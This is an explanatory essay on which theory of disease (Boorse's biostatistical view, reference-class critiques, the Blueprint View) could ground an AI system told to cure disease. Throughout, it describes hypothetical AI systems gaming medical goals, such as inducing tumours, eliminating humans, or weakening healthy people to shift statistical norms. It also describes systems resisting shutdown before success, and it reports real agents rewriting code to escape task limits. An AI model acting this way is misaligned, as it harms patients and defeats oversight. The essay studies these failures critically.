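# Which concept of health should ground AI systems pursuing medical goals

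## Why an instruction to cure disease needs a definition of disease

An artificial intelligence (AI) system told to "cure disease" would have to change human bodies, but the instruction doesn't specify which bodily states count as disease. Philosophers of medicine have disagreed about this since at least the 1970s. Some think disease is a matter of biological fact, while others think people call a condition a disease partly because they consider it bad to have. Doctors can mostly work without an answer because patients usually come to them with a complaint and can refuse treatment. A system following a general instruction across a whole population may have no complaints or refusals to guide it.

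In this debate, "disease" has a broader meaning than in everyday speech and includes injuries such as a broken leg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* sets aside the difference between diseases and injuries because they raise much the same conceptual problems. Some philosophers prefer "pathological condition" as the umbrella term for diseases, injuries, defects and disorders.

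### Satisfying the words of a medical goal

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that people ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer, ideally as quickly as possible, because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the entire biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure.

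When an objective leaves out something that people care about, the best plan for reaching it pushes the missing thing to an extreme. The request in the story specified a fast cure but left out the health of the test subjects. Adding exceptions helps only slowly. In Russell's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and the car drives at 180 miles per hour. The passenger adds the speed limit, and the car swerves through traffic, braking and accelerating as hard as it can. Russell grants that enough additions eventually produce decent driving, but driving is a local task that engineers can rehearse in simulators, and nobody has a simulator for a plan that acts on the whole human race at once.

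The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. The EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines it as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. In an example from *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), developers train a system to maximise the number of smiling humans, and the system finds that filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans would satisfy the specification even better. That system uses the wrong criterion for success, whereas Russell's cancer system pursues a real cure for real cancer and causes disaster only through its methods.

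An AI system told to "end disease" could do so by eliminating humans, since a world without people has no sick people in it. In the Mindscape interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell describes a similar problem with a system whose only goal is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest plan is to get rid of the humans. If killing is forbidden, the system can instead spend decades persuading people that it is immoral to have children, until no people remain.

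This would clearly be a failure, but less extreme cases are hard to judge without philosophy. Suppose a system ends disease by rebuilding human bodies so thoroughly that nothing in them can break down, and the people concerned would have refused if asked. Whether the system did what it was told depends on what disease is. Such an outcome is an unwanted redesign, meaning a change to bodies or minds that satisfies the stated medical goal but that the people changed would reject.

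These are all thought experiments. The nearest thing to a real case in Russell's book is social media, where he says algorithms built to maximise clicks learned to change users' preferences so that users became easier to predict. In a later interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he more cautiously calls this one of many explanations for the social damage.

### Medical promises and medical systems

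People outside philosophy also talk about AI curing disease. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist, complains of hearing "over and over and over again" that AI will cure cancer, and that this is why somebody must build superintelligence. Javorsky is a critic summarising a general promise, which doesn't show what objective, if any, engineers write into a system. The Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky directs the Futures Program, summarises the case against the promise: the complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

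If Javorsky is right, Russell's scenario is further off than the promises suggest. But much weaker systems also need a definition of disease, because they too have to sort the sick from the well. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) surveys networks of AI agents that divide a medical task among themselves and work with varying degrees of independence. Researchers have tried such networks in exploratory studies on summarising evidence, writing clinical notes, predicting risk, and supporting diagnosis and treatment planning. As of February 2026, Ranisch and Salloch found mostly programmatic debate and only a few examples tested in health care. They also quote a forecast that these systems might order diagnostic tests or adjust drug doses by themselves. A system that adjusts doses needs a standard for which readings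 are abnormal and which of those matter.

The same survey mentions agents that modified their environment to reach a goal, even rewriting code to get around the limits of their task. Ranisch and Salloch warn that shortcuts like these would put patients at serious risk. Rewriting code is far less extreme than giving everyone tumours, but researchers have described it in actual systems.

### What a definition would have to settle

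People might want a definition of disease to settle three questions for an AI system with a medical goal: which conditions to treat, when the work is finished, and which means are allowed. These questions are easy to confuse, and a definition that answers one well may be useless for another.

An AI system told to cure disease must first determine which conditions count as diseases. It can't rely on what doctors treat, because doctors also prescribe contraceptives and look after pregnant women. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, pregnancy is not a disease, although pregnancy and childbirth have historically been major killers. A system that learned its list of diseases from the work of clinics could include pregnancy among the conditions to eradicate. High blood pressure is a harder case because its status depends on which conception of disease the system uses. In an older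 medical conception, disease involves a destructive process in some organ. More recent medicine also counts raised risk as disease, even in a person with no symptoms and no clearly destructive process. A system using this "actuarial" model would have a far longer list of patients, many of whom feel well.

The definition of health also affects whether a system can ever finish its task. Russell retells an example that the mathematician Norbert Wiener took from Goethe, in which the sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water without saying how much or knowing how to make it stop. If health is just the absence of disease, a system told to make everyone healthy could finish when the last disease is gone. The World Health Organization's 1948 constitution instead defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being". Probably nobody has ever been in that state for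 long, so a system aiming at it would never finish. This matters more for a machine than for a health ministry. Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any definite objective, including curing cancer, has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it succeeds. A system whose objective can never be completed would always have that reason.

The cancer story is about the means a system uses, and a definition of disease may do little to constrain those. Any serious theory counts cancer as a disease, including the tumours that the system induced. Those tumours would have counted against the plan if the system had been instructed to keep the total amount of disease low, but it was instructed to find a cure. So a definition can rule out means that make people ill, but it has no obvious bearing on a plan to deceive people, or to operate on them without their consent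 to remove a real disease.

### Naturalism, normativism and hybrid theories

Naturalism is the view that biological facts, without any value judgement, determine whether a condition is a disease. Parts of the body have functions, and biologists can find out when a part fails to perform its function. Christopher Boorse published the most influential statement of the view in 1975.

Normativists think that calling a condition a disease involves judging it bad, harmful or unwanted. According to the strongest versions of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls constructivism, biologists cannot identify malfunctions without relying on value judgements. In this view, people first judge a condition undesirable, then look for the bodily process that causes it and call that process abnormal.

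A hybrid theory asks for two things at once: a dysfunction, meaning that some part or process fails to do what it biologically should, and harm to the person who has it. A dysfunction that does no harm is then not a disease, and neither is a misery in which no part of the body has failed. (The labels vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia's "naturalism" already includes a clause about harm, so a good part of what it puts under that heading is hybrid in the terms used here.)

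An AI system using any of the three theories would set a broken leg. The bone can't bear weight, a failure any physiologist can confirm, and the patient is in pain and wants it mended.

Naturalist, normativist and hybrid theorists disagree about short stature. Suppose two boys of the same age are equally short, well below the height of their classmates. One has a pituitary gland that makes too little growth hormone. The other has short parents and glands that work normally. A naturalist finds a disease only in the first boy. A normativist can ask whether it is bad to be that short, and if it is bad for one boy, it is presumably bad for the other, who faces the same teasing and the same trouble reaching high shelves. A hybrid theorist agrees with the naturalist about the second boy, but counts the first as diseased only if the deficiency harms him. Doctors who could prescribe growth hormone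 to either boy face this choice one family at a time. An AI system with a general instruction to cure disease would face it for every short child at once, and whether it treated healthy short children as patients would depend on which theory it used.

### Would a capable system simply know what people mean?

An AI told to cure cancer might know that nobody wanted it to cause tumours and still cause them, if its objective doesn't rule them out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals and yet fail to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the machine may well understand the problems, but if its objective omits them, they are "none of its concern". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*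 (2022) likewise argues that an AI may well know what people wanted and still not do it unless what it optimises for is aligned with human values.

Both replies rely on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

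This argument seems right for a machine that pursues one fixed objective. It applies less to systems that, before being given a task, learn from large amounts of human writing and are then trained to follow instructions in their ordinary sense. Such a system is unlikely to take "cure cancer" as permission to cause cancer. How reliably it keeps to the ordinary sense when a shortcut is available is an empirical question, and the agents that rewrote code to get around their limits are a reason not to assume that it always will.

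The objection has a second weakness, which is that people themselves lack a shared understanding of disease in the disputed cases, where the system would need it. Even simple requests rely on shared understanding. Russell observes in the Aventine interview that a passenger who asks a taxi driver for the airport has not stated a complete objective. The request works because the driver already understands what else the passenger cares about, including the safety of pedestrians.

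Until the 1970s, for example, most psychiatrists considered homosexuality a mental illness. Activists argued that the diagnosis rested on moral disapproval, and their lobbying, rather than any new discovery, changed the classification. Constructivists think the diagnosis followed the values of its time, while naturalists think psychiatrists had misapplied their own concept. An AI system in 1965 that worked out exactly what most psychiatrists meant by "mental illness" and acted on it faithfully would have tried to cure gay people, because it would have learned the psychiatrists' mistakes along with their use of the term.

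Someone therefore has to choose a definition of disease or a way for the machine to act without one. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes that the machine stay uncertain about its objective. He told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that it should treat a request as evidence of what people want.

Philosophers developed theories of disease for people who train doctors, decide what health insurance should cover, or argue over psychiatric diagnoses, not for people who design machines. Those readers already had law, professional ethics and patients who could refuse treatment, so the philosophers could leave the choice of means to others. Applying the theories to AI is largely inference. For instance, we have to work out from Boorse's definition what a machine would do with it, and Boorse is not responsible for the result.

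## Disease as below-normal function: Boorse's biostatistical theory

Christopher Boorse's version of naturalism starts from an old medical saying, that health is the absence of disease. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, points out that the saying is empty until somebody explains what a disease is without mentioning health. His own explanation, the biostatistical theory, relies on two ideas that he thinks involve no value judgement: biological function and statistical normality. It has four clauses, slightly simplified here:

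1. The reference class, the group against which to judge an individual, is "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". In practice it is an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine.
2. The normal function of a part is whatever that part typically contributes, within the reference class, to its owner's survival and reproduction.
3. An organism is healthy when each of its internal parts is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
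4. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

Boorse restated the clauses in 2014, replacing "disease" with "pathological condition" and the "and" between survival and reproduction with "or". *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* reproduces this version.

The word "typically" in the second clause rules out effects that help an organism only by accident. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping is what typically keeps animals alive. If a squirrel escapes being run over because its tail catches in a crack, defence against cars doesn't become a function of squirrel tails.

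"Efficiency" means how well a process serves survival and reproduction, not how much of the process there is. The thyroid gland's function is to secrete the right amount of hormone, so an overactive thyroid, which secretes too much, is inefficient. Unusually high efficiency is never a disease, so a long-distance runner with an exceptionally efficient heart is healthy. Readiness matters because many functions are idle most of the time. A haemophiliac who is never injured still has a disease, because their blood would not clot if it had to.

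The clauses don't specify how far below average a function must fall. Boorse says the cutoff can only be a convention, but he thinks the choice rarely matters because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

Later in the paper, Boorse adds a clause that he describes as more speculative than the rest. If polluted air irritated everybody's lungs, irritated lungs would be typical and therefore not diseased under the fourth clause, although doctors would consider them diseased. He therefore proposes that a limitation on functional ability "caused by environmental agents" can also be a disease, however common it is.

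### What the theory explains

Haemophilia is a disease and the inability to regrow a severed leg is not, although both are bad to have. Boorse's explanation is that human blood typically clots and human legs typically don't grow back. If humans typically regrew limbs, a person who couldn't would count as diseased. By the same reasoning, failure to make insulin is a disease and failure to make vitamin C is not, because human bodies normally make insulin but have to get vitamin C from food. Colour blindness is a disease and the inability to smell carbon monoxide isn't, although the second probably kills more people.

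These pairs count against the view that a disease is simply a bad condition. As Boorse notes, being short may spoil a person's life more than a mild allergy does, yet only the allergy is a disease. Diseases can also be useful. Cowpox could save someone's life during a smallpox epidemic, and short-sightedness could keep a conscript out of the infantry. Doctors would still call both diseases, because a person's situation changes the effect of a deficit but not the deficit itself.

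The theory also covers animals and plants. Boorse says that biological facts, not economic ones, determine what counts as a healthy hen or cow, so a vet who diagnoses a sick hen is not just reporting the farmer's interests.

Boorse's main opponent in 1977 was the philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, who thought doctors list conditions as diseases for a variety of reasons. Engelhardt suggested that rabies is on the list because it is unpleasant and fatal, shingles mainly because it hurts, phenylketonuria because it damages intelligence, and vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment in patches, because it looks odd. Boorse answers that all four are diseases for the same reason, which is that some part of the body isn't doing its normal job. This is true even of vitiligo, since the missing pigment normally absorbs ultraviolet light. He adds that a theory as flexible as Engelhardt's can't explain why medicine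 has its actual list, because it would fit any other list equally well.

Boorse's theory doesn't perfectly match medicine's list of diseases. Reference works include some harmless deformities, such as a missing earlobe, that disturb no function, and Boorse treats these as anomalies. But the theory makes definite predictions about thousands of conditions and gets most of them right, which its early rivals could not do.

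### How much there would be to cure

In Boorse's view, judging that something is a disease doesn't imply that anyone should treat it, and how far to pursue health is a question of values. He separates theoretical health, the absence of all disease, from practical health, which is roughly the absence of treatable illness. A designer who ignored that distinction could give an AI system the goal of eliminating everything that Boorse's theory counts as disease.

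The task would be enormous. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt objected that, on this theory, a single cell that fails to perform its function makes a person unhealthy. Since everyone has many dying or malfunctioning cells, everyone would be ill. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, repeats the answer he gave in 1997. He denies that everyone is ill, because illness is more serious than disease, but agrees that everyone contains some pathology, even if it is as trivial as one dead cell: "to the pathologist no one is normal". He makes an exception for tissues that work by constant death and renewal, such as the outer skin, and for sperm, since hundreds of millions of them cannot all be ready to fertilize the same egg.

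Pathologists define emphysema, for example, as permanent enlargement of the lungs' air spaces with breakdown of their walls. By that definition, Boorse says, up to half the population has it, mostly in small patches that never cause symptoms. An American health survey put the figure at 1.8% of adults, but it counted only those who had been told by a health-care provider that they had the disease. Boorse concludes that clinicians and pathologists use the same word for different things. In a city of a million adults, an AI system that adopted the clinicians' usage would count 18,000 people as having emphysema, and one that adopted the pathologists' usage could count 500,000.

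Other diseases have the same long silent phase. By age 20, most people have fatty streaks in their coronary arteries, the earliest sign of the process that later causes heart attacks. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys more than 90% of the cells that make insulin before the classic signs appear. Boorse holds that the patient has a disease from the moment the first immune cell attacks an insulin-producing cell. He uses these cases against Jerome Wakefield, who thinks a dysfunction must also be harmful to count as a disorder.

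Early detection of diabetes or heart disease could save many lives, so some of this extra work would be worth doing. But a system that can't cure everything needs to know what to cure first, and the four clauses determine only whether a state is a disease, not how bad it is. Boorse remarks that complete freedom from disease is the same however doctors distinguish one disease from another. That is true of a perfectly healthy body, but a system treating imperfect bodies would get different results depending on whether it counted diseased people, separate diseases or damaged cells.

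The system would also have to count the damage it caused. Boorse observes that all surgery produces pathology, if only a tiny scar, and that most surgery exchanges a greater pathology for a lesser one. A surgeon needs some measure of severity to judge whether that exchange is worthwhile. A system that only counted pathological conditions might refuse to remove one tumour because the operation would leave two scars.

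### An average that moves

An AI system using Boorse's theory would judge people against an average that its own work could change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores for kidney efficiency in a reference class follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. If doctors count a score as diseased when it is more than two standard deviations below the average, the cut-off is 70, and about 2.3% of people fall below it. The percentage is the same for any bell curve under this rule.

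| What the system does | Average | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 15 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Raises everyone by 50 points | 150 | 15 | 120 | 2.3% |
| Moves everyone a third of the way to the average | 100 | 10 | 80 | 2.3% |
| Restores every diseased person to 100 | 100.8 | 14.0 | 72.9 | 1.3% |
| Lowers everyone except the diseased by 10 points | 90.2 | 14.5 | 61.2 | 0.9% |

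Raising everyone's score by 50 points would be a medical triumph, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of disease. Someone with a new score of 115 would count as diseased, although that score was in the top sixth of the population before the improvement.

Narrowing the spread reduces the diseased share only if the cut-off stays a fixed number of points below the average. If the cut-off remained 30 points below, narrowing the standard deviation to 10 would reduce the share from 2.3% to about 0.1%. If the cut-off depends on the standard deviation, as in the table, it moves closer to the average as the spread shrinks, and the share stays the same as long as the curve keeps its shape. To reduce the share, the system would then have to change that shape by bringing the worst-off closer to everyone else.

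Curing the sick does change the shape of the distribution. Once every diseased person scores 100, the average rises slightly, the spread shrinks and the cut-off moves up from 70 to 72.9. People who scored between 70 and 72.9 now count as diseased, even though their scores haven't changed. If the system cures them too, the cut-off rises again. This cycle eventually ends, after the system has treated nearly 5% of the original population.

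In the last row, the most worrying option, the system leaves the diseased alone and makes everybody else worse. The cut-off falls to 61.2, and nearly four-fifths of the diseased now count as normal, although their bodies haven't changed. After a single round, damaging almost 98% of the population has reduced the disease rate more than curing the sick did.

Boorse would surely reject this result, and his theory can avoid it in some cases. If the system lowered everyone's kidney function with a drug or a pollutant, the damage would count as disease under the environmental clause, which covers limitations caused by environmental agents even when everyone has them.

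Genetic changes are harder to exclude, because Boorse admits that his view does not allow for a universal genetic disease. For the same reason, he does not count normal ageing as a disease when the decline comes from within. Suppose a system edited a weakness into every human embryo. The first generation might count as diseased, since one could call the editing tool an environmental agent. But their children would inherit the weakness as part of their own constitution, and it would be typical of their age and sex, so it would not be a disease under the theory.

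Infection is an uncertain case. In the 2024 paper, Boorse says that nothing typical of a species is a disease, and applies this to the Epstein-Barr virus, which about 95% of adults carry. He argues that its typical effects are normal, even though it kills some of the cells it infects. But a virus comes from the environment, as polluted air does, and it is hard to see why universal lung irritation from pollution should be a disease if near-universal cell death from a virus isn't. Boorse partly answers this by noting that the microbes people normally carry are often beneficial, but that wouldn't apply to a harmful virus that an AI system had spread to everyone.

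Boorse could also draw on his 1977 paper, where he loosely describes a disease as falling short of a level that other members of the species have reached "for millennia". If this means that the standard comes from a long stretch of history and not from the current population, the theory works much better. The cut-off in the example would stay at 70. After everyone had gained 50 points, only about one person in twenty million would still be below it, so the system could finish its work. Lowering the healthy by 10 points would raise the share of diseased people from 2.3% to about 9%, so the system would have no reason to do it.

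However, the remark isn't part of the definition, and none of the definition's four clauses mentions a date. Boorse also doesn't specify how long a change must last before it becomes the new standard. Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, takes the theory to imply that a disease would no longer count as pathological if it were prevalent for long enough. If so, an AI system could meet its health goal by keeping people weak for enough generations that their weakness counted as normal. A designer could prevent this by fixing the standard to human functioning as it was before the system began its work, but that would add to Boorse's theory.

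Boorse had little reason to specify a date because he assumed the human design would hardly change. He says biological designs have "a massive constancy" on all but evolutionary time scales, because natural selection removes most departures from them. Medicine depends on this constancy. A doctor who suspects pancreatitis expects the patient to have a pancreas near the stomach that makes the usual enzymes. The assumption is safe for ordinary medicine, but it would fail if a machine could alter a whole population within a generation.

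### Efficiency without averages

Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, offers a friendly revision of Boorse's theory that relies less on averages. He argues that the important comparison is between more and less efficient functioning, regardless of how common each level is. One set of capacities is more efficient than another if it makes its system more likely to achieve its goal. If George's hip becomes too painful to walk on after a couple of blocks and Peter's lets him walk for miles, Peter's hip is healthier, even if most people have hips like George's.

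Statistics have a smaller role in Hausman's account. Physiologists use the median, the middle value in the reference class, to decide what level of functioning is adequate, and then judge how much worse a particular case is. The median doesn't matter in two kinds of case. A level of functioning that seriously threatens the body's goals, as paralysis or severe diarrhoea does, is pathological however common it is, provided that a better level is readily attainable. And if perfect functioning is readily attainable, it is the standard, so healthy teeth have no decay even if few people have such teeth.

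Hausman also makes these judgements relative to "benchmark" environments, which are widespread, long-lasting and stable. Without this benchmark, scurvy would count as healthy in a place where nobody could get vitamin C, because it would be normal there.

This largely deals with the system that damages healthy people, because on Hausman's account everyone it had weakened would be less healthy than before, whatever happened to the average. His standard of readily attainable perfection could cause a different problem. If an AI system made some perfect level of functioning easy to reach for long enough to create a new benchmark environment, people with what had been ordinary bodies might count as pathological, which would give the system more to treat. The position of the line between health and pathology would matter for a system whose task was to move everyone across it, although Hausman himself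 thinks it doesn't matter much theoretically.

### Who belongs in the reference class

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse can't take the reference class for granted, as the examples so far have done. A woman with a level of testosterone that is normal for men generally counts as diseased, so the theory needs separate classes for men and women. But if very heavy drinkers also had their own class, damaged livers would be typical of it, and the theory would count those livers as healthy. Boorse therefore needs a reason to allow classes based on sex and age but not on drinking. The reason can't be that heavy drinkers are unhealthy, because health is what he is trying to define. It also has to be a matter of fact if his theory is to be free of values.

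Boorse describes a reference class as a natural class of uniform design. This suggests three possible reasons for giving the sexes, but not people with a disease, their own reference classes, and Kingma rejects each. Diseases occur in nature as much as the sexes do. Frequency doesn't help, since short-sightedness is very common and queen bees are very rare, yet queens surely deserve their own class. People with Down's syndrome are also recognisably uniform, and the syndrome is as much "written in the genes" as being male is. Anyone who appeals to evolution would have to explain why natural selection maintains some diseases, such as sickle-cell anaemia. Boorse can't easily make that appeal, because he denies that evolutionary history determines what functions are.

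Kingma then imagines a rival theory, the XST, which is like Boorse's except that it divides people into classes by sexual orientation as well as by age and sex. Homosexuality is a disease on Boorse's theory, because it interferes with reproduction that is typical for the person's age and sex, but it is normal on the XST. Boorse accepts that his theory has this result, and adds that it doesn't make homosexuality bad or something to treat. Kingma says that no empirical fact shows which theory is right, so the choice between them is evaluative. She grants that the rest of the theory can be free of values once someone has fixed the classes.

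For an AI system, that choice could determine whether it classed gay people as patients. If Kingma is right, medical data could not settle the matter, because both theories are consistent with the same data. A system that could choose its own reference classes could also make everyone count as healthy without treating anyone, by comparing each patient only with people who have the same condition.

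Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, reports and criticises Boorse's reply to Kingma. Boorse compares the dispute to one about the word "mare". Someone could define a mare as an adult female mammal, which would make some pigs mares, but biologists use the word only for horses. Boorse thinks that choosing the definition that fits their usage involves no value judgement, and that medical usage supports his theory in the same way. Werkhoven objects that anyone who knows English knows that mares are horses, whereas knowing the word "disease" doesn't tell anyone whether homosexuality is one. Critics can also reply that medical usage simply reflects the values of doctors.

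Werkhoven still thinks Kingma's objections fail. He argues that the charge of circularity confuses what a definition means with how philosophers justify it. People can understand "statistically normal for one's age and sex" without knowing which conditions are diseases, even if philosophers chose that wording because it gives the right answers in clear cases. This seems correct, and a machine could likewise calculate what is normal for an age group without a concept of health.

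His answer about values is less decisive. He argues that even if people first sorted conditions by whether they liked them, researchers might discover a purely biological feature that the disliked conditions share. He also doubts that people sorted them that way, since cowpox and sterility can be welcome and are still pathological. Cases like these show that "disease" doesn't just mean "unwanted condition", but values could still influence the choice of classes in disputed cases, where medical usage has changed under pressure, as it did over homosexuality. Boorse excluded mental health from his 1977 argument because the use of medical terms there was so controversial.

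*Health as a Secondary Property* takes a position between these two. It accepts Kingma's point that nothing objective picks out Boorse's classes, and asks why they shouldn't also be defined by postcode or make of car, but it still denies that disease is value-laden. A choice can be arbitrary without being a value judgement. That might defend Boorse's theory against normativism, but it wouldn't help a designer, who would still have to choose the classes.

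Another suggestion, from Wiśniewski's *A note on being healthy*, is to admit a reference class only if its members' prospects of survival and reproduction are no worse than those of the species as a whole. This rules out heavy drinkers, but it also rules out 80-year-olds, whose prospects on both counts are worse than average, and Boorse's theory needs a class for them.

Hausman doesn't answer Kingma's objection directly, but under his revision less depends on the choice of reference class. A heavy drinker's damaged liver clears poisons less well than an undamaged one, whichever class the drinker belongs to. The class still affects where adequate functioning begins, because that threshold usually depends on the class's median.

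### Bone density

Boorse's more practical reply is that rival concepts of health "exist only in the minds of philosophers", while doctors already use his. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, tests this claim against how doctors diagnose osteoporosis, a disease in which bones become fragile.

Bone density falls with age, so Boorse's theory implies that doctors should compare an old woman with other old women. But in 1994 the World Health Organization defined osteoporosis as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. In 2007 it specified white American women aged 20 to 29 as the comparison group, including for men aged 50 or over. Doctors in any country may therefore diagnose an old man by comparing him with people of a different age and sex.

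Binney finds that doctors chose this group in order to predict fractures. Men and women with the same measured bone density have about the same risk of breaking a bone, so doctors thought it unreasonable to give them different diagnoses. They knew about the alternatives, and some said it was strange to ignore age, but they cared more about identifying people at risk. The World Health Organization also considered starting from people who had already had fractures and setting the cut-off above their average. This would reverse Boorse's procedure by defining health by distance from the sick.

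Boorse acknowledges that osteoporosis is a problem for his theory. He suggests that old age may not be a separate stage of the human design, in which case young adults would be the right comparison for the old. He concedes that this would make menopause a disease, and it wouldn't explain why doctors compare men's bone density with women's. He could also say that low bone density is only a risk factor that doctors have mistaken for a disease. Binney replies that fragility is a plausible measure of how badly bone is functioning, and that doctors estimate fragility by estimating risk.

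Osteoporosis alone doesn't show that doctors generally choose their reference classes this way. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) adds a second example, low bone density in children, where doctors adjust for puberty, body size and muscle mass as well as age and sex. They calibrate these classes using what they already know about which children are healthy. Together the two cases are good evidence against Boorse's claim that doctors never face such a choice, and they weaken any defence of his classes that relies on medical usage.

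Schwartz suggests that philosophers can keep the theory without that claim if they treat definitions of disease as proposals for how to use the word, rather than discoveries about what it already means. Boorse's theory could then be a good proposal even where it doesn't match what doctors do, but its defenders would have to show that adopting it is useful. Designers of medical software must likewise justify the definition they adopt. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* applies Kingma's objection to the question of when snoring becomes unhealthy, and asks why "young adults" should be a suitable comparison group when "people with obesity" is not.

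The World Health Organization's cut-off classed about 30% of postmenopausal women as having osteoporosis. If a system kept the cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations below the average but compared each woman with others her own age, only about 0.6% would qualify, assuming bone density follows a bell curve. About one in three women over 50 will break a bone because of fragility, so a system that followed Boorse's clauses exactly would class most of the women who will have these fractures as healthy.

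## Function fixed by history or design, and what counts as disease in a rebuilt body

Some naturalists avoid choosing a comparison group by defining a body part's function as the effect for which it was selected in the past, which philosophers call a selected-effect function. Kidneys, for example, filter waste from the blood and help regulate blood pressure. People have kidneys today because these effects helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so these effects are the kidneys' functions.

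Boorse would give kidneys the same functions, but only because filtering typically helps people survive now. The two accounts differ on the AI system that edits a weakness into every human embryo. If the weakness made kidneys filter half as well, the weak kidneys would eventually count as normal under Boorse's four clauses. On the selected-effect account they would all be dysfunctional, because the system can't change what their ancestors' kidneys were selected for.

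Historical accounts can specify what a kidney should do even when it can't do it. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, notes that many philosophers see this as a distinct advantage. An account based on present contributions only describes what the kidney does, so Boorse has to add statistics to get a standard.

Some versions of the account, however, base function on distant evolution and others on more recent selection. On a recent-selection version, an AI system that controlled who had children could eventually change what kidneys were for. That would be harder than moving an average, because weak kidneys would have to spread through selection for something they did. But a designer who wanted a permanent standard would still have to specify which period of history counted.

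### The Blueprint View

Hundertmark (2026), in *What Health Is*, uses selected functions to build a theory of health. He starts from abilities, because a broken leg impairs health by stopping someone from walking. But an Argentinian who never learned Mandarin also lacks an ability and isn't ill. A theory based on abilities must therefore specify which abilities matter and how much of each a healthy person needs.

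His answer, the Blueprint View, is that an organism is completely healthy if and only if it is at least as able in every respect as it would be in its "design state", where every part that can work well or badly is fully functional. To judge someone's health, we imagine repairing all their faulty parts while leaving everything else, including their surroundings, unchanged, and ask what they could then do. Someone with a broken leg could walk, and someone with social anxiety disorder would find company easier. An introvert would be no more sociable, because introversion doesn't come from a faulty part.

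Hundertmark compares the design state to a coffee machine fresh from its box, with a working switch and a jug that doesn't leak. In an organism, selection rather than a designer determines what counts as working order. Being able to perform a function isn't enough, since a heart could pump reliably while using three times the normal energy, and a pineal gland could secrete melatonin, the hormone that helps to time sleep, at every hour of the day. A fully functional part must also lack the harmful tendencies that would have prevented its selection. There are infinitely many of these, so Hundertmark accepts that nobody can fully describe working order for even one organ. An AI system using the Blueprint View would have to estimate what counts as working order from incomplete knowledge.

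Hundertmark objects to averages mainly because they can reflect things unrelated to health. The number of people who speak Mandarin depends on schooling, and an epidemic or a change in diet can make an impairment typical. He also thinks people differ too much for a shared standard to work. A mechanic can compare a car with others of the same model because they were all built to one specification, but can learn little about a custom-built prototype this way. Hundertmark thinks organisms are more like the prototype. Broad reference classes mix people who need different abilities to be healthy, while classes narrow enough to avoid this would be too small to show what is typical.

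The Blueprint View avoids the problem of the moving average, because changing other people's kidneys doesn't change what a person's own kidneys should do. An AI system could therefore finish its work. It would also have fewer patients than under Boorse's theory, because Hundertmark accepts that a person whose abilities are unaffected is completely healthy. One dead cell wouldn't make someone less healthy, but a cancer cell might, because the risk that it will multiply makes them less able to carry out long-term plans, such as seeing their children grow up.

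The view also makes the dispute over sexual orientation depend on how the relevant traits evolved, rather than on which reference classes to use. Hundertmark suggests that balancing selection, which keeps several variants of a trait in a population, may have preserved traits associated with homosexuality. If so, being gay involves no departure from a person's design state. That gives the question a factual answer, but an AI system's treatment of gay people would then depend on an evolutionary hypothesis that could be wrong.

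Voluntary sterilisation is a more awkward case, because it removes an ability the person would have in their design state. Hundertmark accepts that this makes them less than completely healthy. An AI system told to make everyone completely healthy would therefore have a reason to reverse the operation. He deals with such cases by adding a practical concept of health, which covers only the design-state abilities important to the person. He thinks importance depends on both preferences and objective needs, and admits that the two are hard to separate. A system using the practical concept would leave most sterilised people alone, but it would have to find out what people care about, which it can't learn from biology.

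### Organisms with no parents

A newly designed organ has no obvious evolutionary past. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, an imaginary lion that forms by chance from molecules in a swamp. It is identical to other lions, and its heart pumps blood as theirs do. But the lion has no ancestors, so its heart has no function on the selected-effect account.

Kingma asks whether the same is true of an organism that engineers assemble from scratch. Nobody had made one when she wrote, but synthetic biologists hoped to build simple cells from self-assembling proteins. Several philosophers had argued that these cells could have only the functions of artefacts. Kingma argues that the cells would have biological functions and would get them from their history.

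Kingma first has to show that selection by humans can create biological functions. A Holstein dairy cow makes far more milk than her calf needs, and farmers breed from her because of it. She compares the milk to nectar, which takes energy to make but attracts the bees that help the flower reproduce. If attracting bees is a biological function of nectar, then attracting human protection is a biological function of the Holstein's milk.

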